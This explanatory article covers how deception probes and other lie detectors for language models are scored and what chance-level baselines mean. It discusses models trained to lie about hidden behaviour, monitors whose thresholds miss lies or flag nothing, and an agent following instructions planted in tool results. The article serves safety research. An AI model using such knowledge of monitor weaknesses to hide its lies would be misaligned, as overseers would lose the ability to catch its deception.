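# What counts as chance performance for deception probes and lie detectors

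## How deception probes are scored and what "chance" can mean

A deception probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing or generating text, to score how likely an answer is to be a lie. Probes are one kind of lie detector. Some others use only the words of a conversation or the probabilities the model assigned to those words. AI safety researchers build these detectors to audit models and monitor them in use, in particular to catch a model that hides a goal from its developers. They test each detector on a labelled set of lies and honest answers and report its performance as a number between 0 and 1. Readers tend to compare that number with 0.5, the score of a coin flip.

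An AUROC of 0.5 is often the wrong baseline. Liars' Bench is a public collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four language models. In one of its datasets, a model has to say whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question, and nearly all the lies are false denials. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule "flag every reply that denies knowledge" on replies from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The rule reached an AUROC of 0.916, meaning that a randomly chosen lie ranks above a randomly chosen honest answer about 92% of the time, with ties counted as half. The rule uses no activations and flags true and false denials alike. A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 on the same replies would be well above 0.5, but that score would give no reason to think the probe had found anything about lying inside the model.

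### What counts as a lie

Most of this work defines a lie as an assertion that the model believes is false. This definition excludes hallucinations, where the model is mistaken, and does not require an intention to mislead. Researchers cannot look up what a model believes, so they use what it says when it has no reason to lie as a proxy. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) kept only the questions that a model answered correctly under an ordinary prompt, then counted a wrong answer to any of these as a lie.

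Researchers use different criteria to label lies and deception, and every score below is measured against a particular set of labels. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) instructed models to play characters such as a staunch flat-earther. They count the character's false claims as lies because those claims contradict what the model says in its default role as an assistant. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, are stricter and require the model to know that it is lying in the context where it lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus more narrowly on strategic deception, where a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They doubt that researchers yet have examples they can label with confidence.

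### How a probe is made

The usual probe is linear, meaning it computes a weighted sum of the activations. To build one, researchers need examples that differ in honesty, and the easiest way to get them is to change the instructions and keep the answer. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) use a method of this kind from earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They take a simple factual statement and write it into the model's reply twice, once after a prompt to pretend to be an honest person and once after a prompt to pretend to be a deceptive one. They run the model over both versions and record the activations at one layer, which gives one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). They drop the last five tokens, so the remaining vectors cover "The blue whale is the..." but not the word that makes the sentence true or false. They label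 the vectors by which prompt came before the statement, so the probe learns whatever separates the two prompts, which may not be dishonesty.

Next comes the choice of weights. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, set out the two common methods. Logistic regression models the probability that an activation vector $h$ comes from a deceptive example as

$$P(\text{lie} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

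where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and fitting means finding the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that best predict the labels. The other method needs no fitting. It subtracts the average honest vector from the average deceptive one:

$$w = \mu_{\text{deceptive}} - \mu_{\text{honest}}.$$

A probe scores a new answer by averaging the answer's activations over its tokens into a single vector $z$ and taking the dot product $w \cdot z$. For example, suppose each vector has two numbers instead of thousands, the honest average is (1, 0), and the deceptive average is (3, 1). Then $w$ is the difference, (2, 1), so an answer at (2, 2) scores 6 and an answer at (1, 1) scores 3. The offset and the squashing function don't change how answers are ordered, so how well a probe ranks lies depends only on the direction of $w$.

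### Other kinds of detector

A trained probe is fitted to labelled examples. A zero-shot direction comes from a separate set of contrasting prompts, and researchers use it as a score without fitting anything to labelled answers of the kind under test. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes a very small one by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which is the difference between a model's activations when it answers "yes" and "no" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. Some information can still leak in through the choice of sign. According to von Klinski and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built a similar direction from the question "Are you being deceptive?" and, going by their results, used it with the opposite sign from the intuitive one.

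Follow-up-question detectors rely on questions put to the model after the suspected lie. Pacchiardi and colleagues asked a fixed set of yes/no questions unrelated to the lie and fed the answers into a logistic regression, so they needed no access to activations. Cooney and colleagues ask "did you lie in the last message?" and train a probe on the activations at the token where the model answers. They also test a token-probability detector, which asks the model 50 unrelated questions and uses the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" for each. Their last detector is a language-model judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the transcript, including the suspect model's written reasoning but not the system prompt. It rates its confidence that the model is lying from 0 to 10 and flags a lie at 8 or above.

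### The metrics, worked on ten answers

Suppose a detector gives these scores to four lies and six honest answers.

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Label | lie | honest | lie | lie | honest | honest | lie | honest | honest | honest |

If the detector flags every answer that scores 5 or more, it flags three of the four lies (A, C and D), so its true-positive rate, or catch rate, is 3/4 = 0.75. It also flags two of the six honest answers (B and E), so its false-positive rate, or false-alarm rate, is 2/6 = 0.33. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, which here is (0.75 + 0.67)/2 = 0.71.

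If the threshold rises to 9, only A is still flagged. The catch rate falls to 0.25, the false-alarm rate to zero and balanced accuracy to 0.63, although no score has changed.

AUROC needs no threshold. It is the share of pairs, each made of one lie and one honest answer, in which the lie scores higher, with ties counting as half. Here there are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. A scores higher than all six honest answers, C higher than five, D higher than four and level with E, and G higher than three. That makes 18.5 out of 24, or 0.77. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) uses AUROC because it needs no threshold and is not affected by the imbalance in the paper's test set, which has three incorrect answers for every correct one. For a rule that only outputs yes or no, such as the denial rule, AUROC equals balanced accuracy.

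The choice of metric can decide whether a detector appears to work. Cooney and colleagues tested the Goldowsky-Dill type of probe on model organisms, which are models they had deliberately trained to lie about a hidden behaviour. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. Its median balanced accuracy was 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, while its AUROC was 0.75. This probably means that the probe still ranked many lies above honest answers but that the threshold was wrong for these models.

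An AUROC well below 0.5, unlike one near 0.5, indicates an inversion, where honest answers tend to rank above lies. Reversing the sign of every score in the table, for example, would give an AUROC of 0.23. Moustafa and colleagues found an inversion on the knowledge-denial dataset with Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, where their logistic-regression probe scored 0.14. Something in the activations separates the two classes there, but a user without the labels cannot know that the score needs flipping.

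### Seven things a detector might fail to beat

"Better than chance" can refer to at least seven different rivals, and each sets its own comparison value.

1. A constant guess. A predictor that ignores its input ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, and so is its balanced accuracy. Plain accuracy has another no-skill score. Calling everything honest is right six times out of ten in the table, and 93.5% of the time on the Llama replies from the opening example, which contain 139 lies and 2,000 honest answers.

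2. A lucky draw. There are 210 ways to hand out four "lie" labels among the ten answers above, and 21 of them give an AUROC of 0.77 or more. A worthless detector would do that well one time in ten. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing interpretability findings against what random computation produces, and shuffling the labels like this is one of the ways it lists.

3. The text alone. If the wording of the transcript gives the label away, a classifier with no access to activations sets the bar. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applies this to models that make up answers: a probe is evidence of information inside the model only insofar as it beats both the majority class and a classifier trained on the prompt text.

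4. An arbitrary direction. When two groups of answers differ a lot in any respect, many directions through activation space will separate them. MacDiarmid and colleagues offered this as the reason their yes/no direction worked so well, in the account that Barez and colleagues give. Al Zami and colleagues measured the effect by scoring 1,000 random directions on the same test rows. On the knowledge-denial dataset, at the middle layer of Llama, the central 95% of their AUROCs reached up to 0.926.

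5. The probe's own capacity to memorise. A trained probe may have thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples. Hewitt and Liang dealt with this for probes of grammar in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). As *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) describes the method, they gave each word type a random label, which only the probe itself could learn, and subtracted the accuracy on that control task from the accuracy on the real one. They named the difference selectivity.

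6. A correlate of lying. von Klinski and colleagues built a test in which the false answer obeys a formatting instruction and the true answer breaks it: asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model's reply is either "[11]" or "(13)". They compute AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones, so a perfect truth detector scores 1 and a pure detector of obedience scores 0. On Llama 3.3 70B every earlier probe except one landed between 0.03 and 0.39.

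7. A cheaper detector. On the model organisms of Cooney and colleagues the best activation probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.65, and the judge that simply read the transcript and the reasoning had 0.82. The judge had some help, because the researchers had used the written reasoning to verify that the models held their hidden beliefs. Still, 0.65 beats a constant guess and loses to a method that needs no activations.

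A probe that passes one of these tests can fail the next. In the main dataset of von Klinski and colleagues, every honest answer follows the default assistant prompt and every lie follows a character prompt, so a predictor that uses only the prompt would score a perfect 1. Most of the earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on this dataset. The follow-up probe of Cooney and colleagues scored 0.901, almost the same as the 0.906 of a probe that Cundy and Gleave had trained on paired truthful and dishonest replies to identical prompts. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both kinds of answer after the same character prompt, the Cooney probe fell to 0.328, while the Cundy and Gleave probe scored 0.901. But the Cundy and Gleave probe scored only 0.032 on the square-brackets test.

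The right baseline also depends on the detector. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied zero-shot directions meant to show whether a model senses that it is being tested. These directions are not fitted to the examples they are scored on, so memorisation is not a concern. A text classifier trained on those examples has seen labels that the direction never had, so Noël does not treat a comparison between the two as fair. Researchers can still choose the direction's prompts, layer and sign. The studies Noël re-examined report the best result over all layers and count a separation with either sign as success. Even a meaningless direction scores above 0.5 under those rules, so the right baseline is the score that meaningless directions reach by the same procedure.

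## Scores a predictor earns when lies and honest answers are unequal in number

The simplest baseline for a lie detector is a predictor that ignores the answer. Its score depends on the metric and on the prevalence $p$, the share of answers that are lies. Suppose it flags each answer as a lie with probability $q$. In a large dataset, it flags a share $q$ of both the lies and the honest answers. The no-skill score for every metric follows from these rates.

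### The no-skill score of each metric

Accuracy is the share of answers the predictor classifies correctly, which here is $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. This is linear in $q$, so its maximum is at $q = 0$ or $q = 1$. Flagging everything gives an accuracy of $p$ and flagging nothing gives $1-p$, so the no-skill score is the larger of the two.

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are lies. For this predictor it equals $p$ at every $q$, because the flagged answers are a random sample of the whole. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the catch rate:

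$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{catch rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{catch rate}} = \frac{2pq}{p+q}.$$

It grows with $q$, so the best blind strategy is to call everything a lie, which earns $2p/(1+p)$.

A precision-recall curve plots precision against the catch rate (recall) as the threshold falls. Random scores give a flat line at height $p$, so the area under the curve is also $p$. Balanced accuracy and AUROC have a no-skill score of 0.5 at every prevalence. *Probing with Noise* (Klubička and Kelleher, 2022) checked the AUROC value by training probes on random vectors in place of the real ones for each sentence, so that a probe could learn only how common each class was. On ten language tasks, the probes' average AUROC stayed between 0.499 and 0.501.

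Al Zami and colleagues used two sets of answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that show how far apart these values can be. In the knowledge-denial dataset from the previous section, only 139 of 2,139 answers are lies. The other set, released by the UK AI Security Institute, has 1,730 lies and 498 honest answers.

| Metric | Best no-skill score | Knowledge denial ($p$ = 0.065) | Institute's answers ($p$ = 0.776) | Equal classes ($p$ = 0.5) |
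| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | max($p$, 1 − $p$) | 0.935 | 0.776 | 0.5 |
| F1, lies as the target | 2$p$/(1 + $p$) | 0.122 | 0.874 | 0.667 |
| Precision-recall area | $p$ | 0.065 | 0.776 | 0.5 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Always predicting "lie" gets an F1 of 0.87 on the Institute's answers, a score that would look respectable in an abstract. F1 also depends on which class the researchers treat as the target. If they looked for honest answers instead, always predicting "honest" would get only 0.37 on the same data. Even with equal classes, always predicting the target class gets an F1 of 0.667 rather than 0.5.

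Some researchers use macro F1, the average of the F1 for lies and the F1 for honest answers, to guard against imbalance. A predictor with no skill scores 0.5 at any prevalence if it flags answers at random at exactly the rate at which lies occur ($q = p$). *PU-Lie* (2025) uses macro F1 on messages from players of the board game Diplomacy, of which 4.5% are deceptive. Its own detector scores 0.60. Three of the seven models in its comparison score 0.39, 0.49 and 0.50, no better than random flagging at that rate, and the results table omits the score for random flagging.

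A detector can be less accurate than always guessing the majority class and still distinguish lies from honest answers better than chance. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, pooled 3,653 text classifiers for human lies. They estimated average accuracy at 74.4% with equal classes and 83.6% where one class makes up 90% of the data, which is below the 90% from always naming the larger class. But a detector that is right on 75% of lies and 75% of honest answers has an accuracy of 75% whatever the proportion of lies. It would also score below the majority guess on data that is 90% one class, though its balanced accuracy would still be 0.75. Loconte and colleagues interpret their result as classifiers failing to exploit the imbalance, which is consistent with this example.

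### AUROC against precision-recall area

AUROC has a fixed no-skill score because it compares the catch rate with the false-alarm rate, and each of these is a share within one class. Precision mixes the classes:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \times \text{catch rate}}{p \times \text{catch rate} + (1-p) \times \text{false-alarm rate}}.$$

A detector that catches half the lies and falsely flags 16% of honest answers would flag about 70 lies and 320 honest answers on the knowledge-denial dataset, a precision of 18%. On the Institute's answers it would flag 865 lies and about 80 honest answers, a precision of 92%. The detector is equally good in both cases, and its AUROC would not change. Relative to blind flagging, the 18% is the larger improvement, at nearly three times the no-skill precision of 6.5%, while the 92% is about 1.2 times the no-skill 77.6%.

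Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued against relying on AUROC for rare classes. They simulated classifiers on 1,000 positives with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. At one point on the ROC curve (the plot of catch rate against false-alarm rate whose area is the AUROC), a classifier made 500 correct flags and 160 false ones in the balanced case. With ten times the negatives, the same 500 correct flags came with 1,600 false ones, and precision fell from about three quarters to about a quarter. They also built two classifiers with the same AUROC of 0.8, one of which put far more true positives at the very top of its ranking, and this difference was visible in the precision-recall curves.

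Saito and Rehmsmeier ran five gene-finding tools on real data with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. The tool with the best AUROC (0.886) had a precision-recall area of 0.054, while another with an AUROC of 0.772 had an area of 0.106. Both areas are well above the no-skill value of 0.008, though they look low.

The advice to prefer precision-recall curves for rare classes is still common. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives it because a low false-alarm rate can still mean many false alarms when negatives are plentiful. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC for a narrower reason. The paper's method has to control the share of false alarms among flagged items, which AUROC does not measure.

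Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, think the general advice rests on a misunderstanding. They simulated three classifiers of fixed skill on 10,000 cases, with positives making up 1%, 10% or 50%, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Each classifier's typical AUROC stayed the same, but its precision-recall area changed drastically. Subtracting the no-skill value, dividing by it or rescaling between it and 1 did not remove this effect, because its size depends on the classifier. So a reader can't compare a precision-recall area of 0.4 on one lie dataset with 0.6 on another, even knowing both prevalences. When only the top of the ranking matters, Richardson and colleagues recommend a partial AUROC, computed up to a false-alarm rate of, say, 10% and rescaled so that chance is again 0.5. In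 their simulations, it distinguished two classifiers that the full AUROC could not, and it did not change with prevalence.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out exactly where the two areas differ. Let $t$ be the score of a randomly chosen lie, and let $\text{flagged}(t)$ be the share of all answers that score above it. Then

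$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big], \qquad \text{PR area} = 1 - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{\text{flagged}(t)}\right],$$

where FPR is the false-alarm rate and $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over lies. Apart from the factor $1-p$, which is the same for every detector on a dataset, the only difference is the division by $\text{flagged}(t)$. Near the top of the ranking few answers are flagged, so a false alarm there costs more.

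In the previous section's worked example of ten answers, an honest answer ranks just above a lie in second and third place (B and C) and again in sixth and seventh (F and G). Swapping either pair raises AUROC by 0.042, because it corrects one of the 24 pairings of a lie with an honest answer. The precision-recall area, computed as the average of the precision at each lie's score, starts at 0.710. Swapping B and C raises it by 0.083, while swapping F and G raises it by 0.024.

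McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice between AUROC and precision-recall area depends on which mistakes matter and has little to do with how rare positives are. They recommend AUROC for comparing methods without a specific use in mind, and also where missing a positive is very harmful. They recommend precision-recall area where false alarms are a serious problem and someone will act only on the highest scores. They found 424 papers stating that precision-recall area is better under imbalance, 167 of which gave no citation for the claim.

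Everyone in this dispute accepts the arithmetic, and for lie detectors it mostly favours AUROC as the headline number. The area under a precision-recall curve depends on the share of lies in the benchmark, which in turn depends on how the builders collected the data. On Llama, that share ranges from 6% to 63% across the five Liars' Bench datasets that need no specially trained liar, and none of these figures estimates how often a deployed model lies. The objection about the top of the ranking still holds, though, because a monitor acts on its highest scores. Reporting a partial AUROC, a catch rate at a low false-alarm rate, or a precision-recall curve drawn at a prevalence the user has reason to expect would address it.

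### Unequal classes in training and in testing

Imbalance in the training set, unlike imbalance in the test set, changes the detector itself. In logistic regression it mainly affects the offset $b$. If the logistic model fits the data well, going from equal classes to one lie per 1,750 honest answers lowers $b$ by about $\ln 1750 \approx 7.5$ and does not change the direction $w$. An answer that the balanced probe gave a 50% chance of being a lie now gets about 0.06%. The ranking of answers stays the same, but anyone who flags answers above 50% will flag almost nothing.

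The direction also suffers when a probe is trained on only a few lies, because so few examples give a poor estimate of it. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, asked whether having many honest examples helps. They trained several types of probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with examples from MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict beliefs it otherwise states. One set of probes got a few dishonest answers and 340 honest ones, and the other got equal numbers of each. They ran a similar experiment on spam email with Gemma-2-9b and 1,750 negatives. For their linear probes, they weighted the training loss so that the rare class counted as much in total as the common one, which removes most of the shift in $b$.

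With 1 to 10 positive examples, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.055 on MASK and 0.045 on spam, averaged over the five best probes. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains fell to 0.007 and 0.000. On MASK, the gain in catch rate at a 1% false-alarm rate did not shrink with more positives; it was 0.034 with few and 0.041 with many. On text messages, a kind of spam the probes had not seen in training, the extra negatives lowered this catch rate slightly. So it seems worth keeping all the honest data when lies are scarce, though the benefit is modest and may not carry over to new kinds of text.

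Tyagi and Heimersheim tested every probe on equal numbers of positives and negatives so that the training imbalance would not skew the scores. Their two metrics, AUROC and the catch rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, did not need this, because neither depends on the prevalence in the test set. A balanced test set does make plain accuracy easier to interpret, because the no-skill score becomes 0.5, and it avoids the noisy estimates that come from having very few examples of one class. But precision measured on a balanced set applies only where half the answers are lies. Where lies are rare, a far smaller share of the alarms will be real, and a user needs the catch rate and the false-alarm rate to work out that share.

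### Pooling datasets with different lie rates

AUROC's immunity to imbalance ends when researchers merge several datasets and compute a single score. Suppose dataset X has 90 lies and 10 honest answers, and dataset Y has 10 lies and 90 honest answers. A detector gives every answer in X a score of 1 and every answer in Y a score of 0. Within each dataset all scores tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. The merged data has 100 lies and 100 honest answers, which looks perfectly balanced, and 10,000 pairs:

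- 8,100 pairs have a lie from X and an honest answer from Y, and the lie wins.
- 1,800 pairs come from the same dataset and tie, which counts as 900 wins.
- 100 pairs have a lie from Y and an honest answer from X, and the lie loses.

The pooled AUROC is 9,000/10,000 = 0.90, from a detector that has only recognised the dataset.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give the general formula. If $w$ is the share of pairs that come from the same group, then

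$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = w\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{cross}}.$$

In the example, $w$ is 0.18. In their own work on predicting whether an AI agent's attempt at a task will fail, $w$ was below 0.0007. On one collection of 80,036 attempts, a predictor that used only each model's failure rate on each task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 but exactly 0.5 within a task. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reports a similar result: giving every task the average difficulty of its benchmark yields an AUROC of 0.806. Part of that comes from distinguishing strong agents from weak ones, since giving all tasks the same difficulty already yields 0.715.

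The same trick works on lie data, with a rule that scores each answer by the lie rate of its dataset. The rule's AUROC is 0.77 over all 11,052 pooled answers in Llama's five Liars' Bench datasets, calculated from the counts that Al Zami and colleagues list. The datasets differ in topic, instructions and format, so a probe trained on a mixture of them could easily learn something close to this rule. Al Zami and colleagues avoid the problem by computing AUROC within each dataset and averaging the results.

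Pooling can also hide a good detector. A detector could rank every lie above every honest answer within X and within Y, yet have a pooled AUROC of 0.19 because it gave all of Y higher scores than all of X. The low AUROC correctly indicates that a single threshold would work poorly across both datasets, but it doesn't measure how well the detector separates lies from honest answers within either one.

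Precision-recall area can also favor groups where positives are common. McDermott and colleagues proved that when positives are rare enough in one group and its scores are well calibrated, the single correction that most raises the pooled area is almost always in the other group. A team that tuned a detector to maximize this area on pooled lie data would tend to improve it on datasets with many lies and neglect those with few.

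Splitting by dataset may not be enough, because questions within a dataset also differ in how often they prompt a lie. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found a similar effect in probes that use a model's early activations to predict whether it will solve a maths problem. A close reconstruction of a published probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849 after four tokens, but 0.496 when Bulut compared only attempts at the same problem. Many datasets have only one answer per question, which makes this comparison impossible. A high AUROC on such data could come entirely from recognising which questions tend to prompt lies. Bulut recommends collecting repeated attempts or, failing that, reporting the score of a predictor that sees only the question.

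## Catch rates at a fixed false-alarm rate

Using a lie detector requires choosing a threshold, which AUROC does not provide. Researchers usually score a reference set of answers they take to be honest and set the threshold so that only 1% of them score above it. They then measure the share of lies that score above the threshold. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that this catch rate can matter more than AUROC in high-stakes uses where monitoring is costly.

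A detector with no skill flags lies and honest answers at the same rate, so at a 1% false-alarm rate, the catch rate to beat is 1%. This holds only if the detector actually flags 1% of the honest answers in the test. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which evaluates detectors of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), distinguishes the nominal false-alarm rate, which researchers aim for, from the realised rate on new data. The realised rate is the one to compare with the catch rate. If a threshold meant to give a 1% false-alarm rate flags 20% of the honest test answers, a detector with no skill will catch 20% of the lies.

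A catch rate means very little without a false-alarm rate. Moustafa and colleagues report catch rates at a default cutoff of 0.5 and leave strict control of false alarms to later work. One of their probes catches 97% of the lies in a dataset where the model must convince the user of something untrue about itself, but its AUROC there is only 0.62. These two numbers imply a minimum false-alarm rate. Every unflagged honest answer scores below the 97% of lies that the probe catches, so the AUROC is at least 0.97 times the share of honest answers left unflagged. That share is therefore at most 0.62/0.97 = 0.64, so the probe flags at least 36% of honest answers.

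### Good ranking and no flags

Al Zami and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe on honest and deceptive instruction prompts and applied it at Llama's middle layer. They set their threshold on 2,000 answers to Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions. On the knowledge-denial dataset, the probe has an AUROC of 0.936 but flags none of the 139 lies at the Alpaca threshold. It also flags none of them four layers earlier, where the AUROC is 0.967.

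This can happen because AUROC compares answers within one dataset, while the threshold comes from another. Adding the same number to every score in a dataset doesn't change its AUROC. For example, the ten answers from the first section score between 0 and 9 and have an AUROC of 0.77. If the top 1% of ordinary chat answers score above 12, the detector flags none of the ten. If something about the setting raised all ten scores by 13, the detector would flag all ten, and the AUROC would still be 0.77.

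Probe scores depend on topic, format and style as well as honesty, so whole datasets can score higher or lower than others. The knowledge-denial replies, for instance, are unlike normal chat replies. All 139 lies scored below the Alpaca threshold, and most of the honest answers scored even lower.

Scores can also shift upwards. Al Zami and colleagues built another direction from role-played characters who deny things they know. At the Alpaca threshold, it flags 88% of the lies in this dataset, but also 95% of the 135 honest denials. Those flagged denials make up about 6% of all the honest answers, six times the intended false-alarm rate.

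Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, try to remove such shifts from the score itself. They append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", write in "Yes." and "No." as alternative replies, and take the difference between the probe's two scores. Anything the context adds to both scores cancels out.

### Thresholds set on the test's own honest answers

Another remedy is to set a separate threshold for each test dataset, using that dataset's honest answers. Al Zami and colleagues did this for several detectors on Llama. Their persona direction is the difference between the model's average activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. For their knowledge direction, they compared the same scripted denial after questions the model can answer and after questions nobody can answer. The table gives averages over five datasets.

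| Detector | AUROC | Lies caught, own 1% threshold | Lies caught, Alpaca threshold | Honest answers flagged, Alpaca threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona direction | 0.899 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Persona and knowledge combined | 0.906 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Logistic-regression probe | 0.778 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Knowledge direction | 0.825 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

With each dataset's own threshold, the no-skill value is 0.01 and all four detectors score well above it. With the Alpaca threshold, the knowledge direction seems to improve from 0.21 to 0.34 because it now flags 23% of honest answers, a rate at which a no-skill detector would score 0.23. The combined detector appears to overtake the persona direction for the same reason.

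Resetting the threshold doesn't always help as much as it did in the knowledge-denial example. With a new threshold, the logistic-regression probe catches 32% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate, up from 28% at 3%. It can't catch most of the remaining lies at a rate this low, because some honest answers score just as high. AUROC can hide this overlap. The knowledge direction has a higher AUROC than the logistic-regression probe but catches fewer lies at a 1% false-alarm rate.

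Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, studied a probe that predicts whether a model will refuse a request. Gao retrained the probe to rank well only in the region below 10% false alarms. Its catch rate at the 10% threshold rose from 0.778 to 0.811, with fewer false alarms, even though its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. When Gao aimed for 5% instead, the catch rate fell from 0.719 to 0.574.

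### A published 96% that became 73.2%

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their deception probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe and could match this performance only by following the released code where it appeared to differ from the described method.

The probe scores an answer by averaging its token scores, so the threshold should be the 99th percentile of the reference answers' averages. The code instead pooled the individual token scores from all the reference answers and took the 99th percentile of those. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold from the answer averages, the catch rate on the role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

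The lies' scores had not changed, so the old threshold must have been too low, flagging more than 1% of the reference answers. An error in this direction is a little surprising, because single tokens usually vary more than averages do, which would push a token-based threshold too high. Cooney and colleagues don't explain this, but differences in answer length could, because longer answers contribute more tokens to the pool.

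Suppose 98 reference answers have 200 tokens each, with token scores between 0 and 1, and two more have only 10 tokens each, with average scores of 3 and 4. The short answers supply about 0.1% of the tokens, so the 99th percentile of the pooled token scores is just below 1. Both short answers exceed it, which makes the false-alarm rate 2%. To flag only one answer in 100, the threshold has to be at 3 or above. A lie averaging 2 would be caught under the pooled threshold but missed under the correct one.

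The corrected catch rate is still 73 times the no-skill value, so the probe does perform better than chance on that dataset. But the original 96% was measured at an unknown false-alarm rate above 1%. According to Cooney and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that threshold selection was unstable and that even using a different layer could change the catch rate a lot.

### Choosing the reference answers

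The meaning of "1% false alarms" depends on which honest answers researchers use. With unrelated chat such as Alpaca, it is the share of everyday traffic that the detector would flag, which is needed to estimate how many alarms reviewers will face on that traffic. Chat answers are also easy to collect, since nobody has to construct a situation in which the model might lie. But the rate may not hold for honest answers in situations where lies occur, as the 23% in the table shows.

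The comparison is fairer when the honest answers come from the same setting as the lies. The false-alarm rate then measures how often the detector mistakes an honest answer for a lie in that setting. Hollinsworth and colleagues used thresholds based on such answers to test two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, one of them truthfully. Their probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the true denials, so the no-skill value is 3%. But this method requires labelled honest answers from the setting. Someone monitoring a model in a new situation won't have them, and their catch rate could be much lower.

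A third option is honest text about deception, such as a story about a con artist or an explanation of how a fraud works. Natarajan and colleagues describe evidence that probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions often flag harmless fiction and role-play. Ordinary chat may contain too little such text to affect the threshold. If the reference set is full of it, the false-alarm rate measures how often the detector mistakes talk of lying for lying. A probe that often makes this mistake would need a higher threshold to stay at the fixed false-alarm rate, and its catch rate would fall. Researchers can also keep a single threshold and report the false-alarm rate separately for each of the three kinds of answer, which shows where the false alarms come from.

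### How many honest answers, and what counts as one

A 1% threshold depends on the few highest scores in the reference set, so a small set gives an unreliable one. Gao uses a standard result to say how many independent honest examples are needed. Suppose the threshold is the highest of $m$ reference scores. The true false-alarm rate can exceed $\alpha$ only if all $m$ examples happened to miss the top fraction $\alpha$ of honest scores, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. Keeping this risk at or below $\delta$ requires

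$$m \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

For 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), a 5% false-alarm rate needs 59 honest examples and a 1% rate needs 299. One of the five datasets behind the table above has only 100 honest answers, so its 1% threshold depends on one or two of them. One of Gao's experiments had 23 independent examples, too few even for a 10% rate, which needs 29. In that case, Gao's procedure sets no threshold, so the monitor never raises an alarm and its false-alarm rate is zero.

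A threshold set using enough examples can still fail if the test cases come from a different distribution. Gao also tested whether probes could predict when an AI agent would carry out instructions planted in its tool results. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions. Another probe, with a threshold meant to give at most 10% false alarms, raised them in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.002, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

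The false-alarm rate and the catch rate also have to count the same thing. If a detector checks $n$ items in a task and raises an alarm when any one of them crosses the threshold, a per-item rate of $\alpha$ becomes

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^n$$

for the whole task, assuming the items are independent. At 5% per item, Gao calculates, ten items give a 40% chance of a false alarm.

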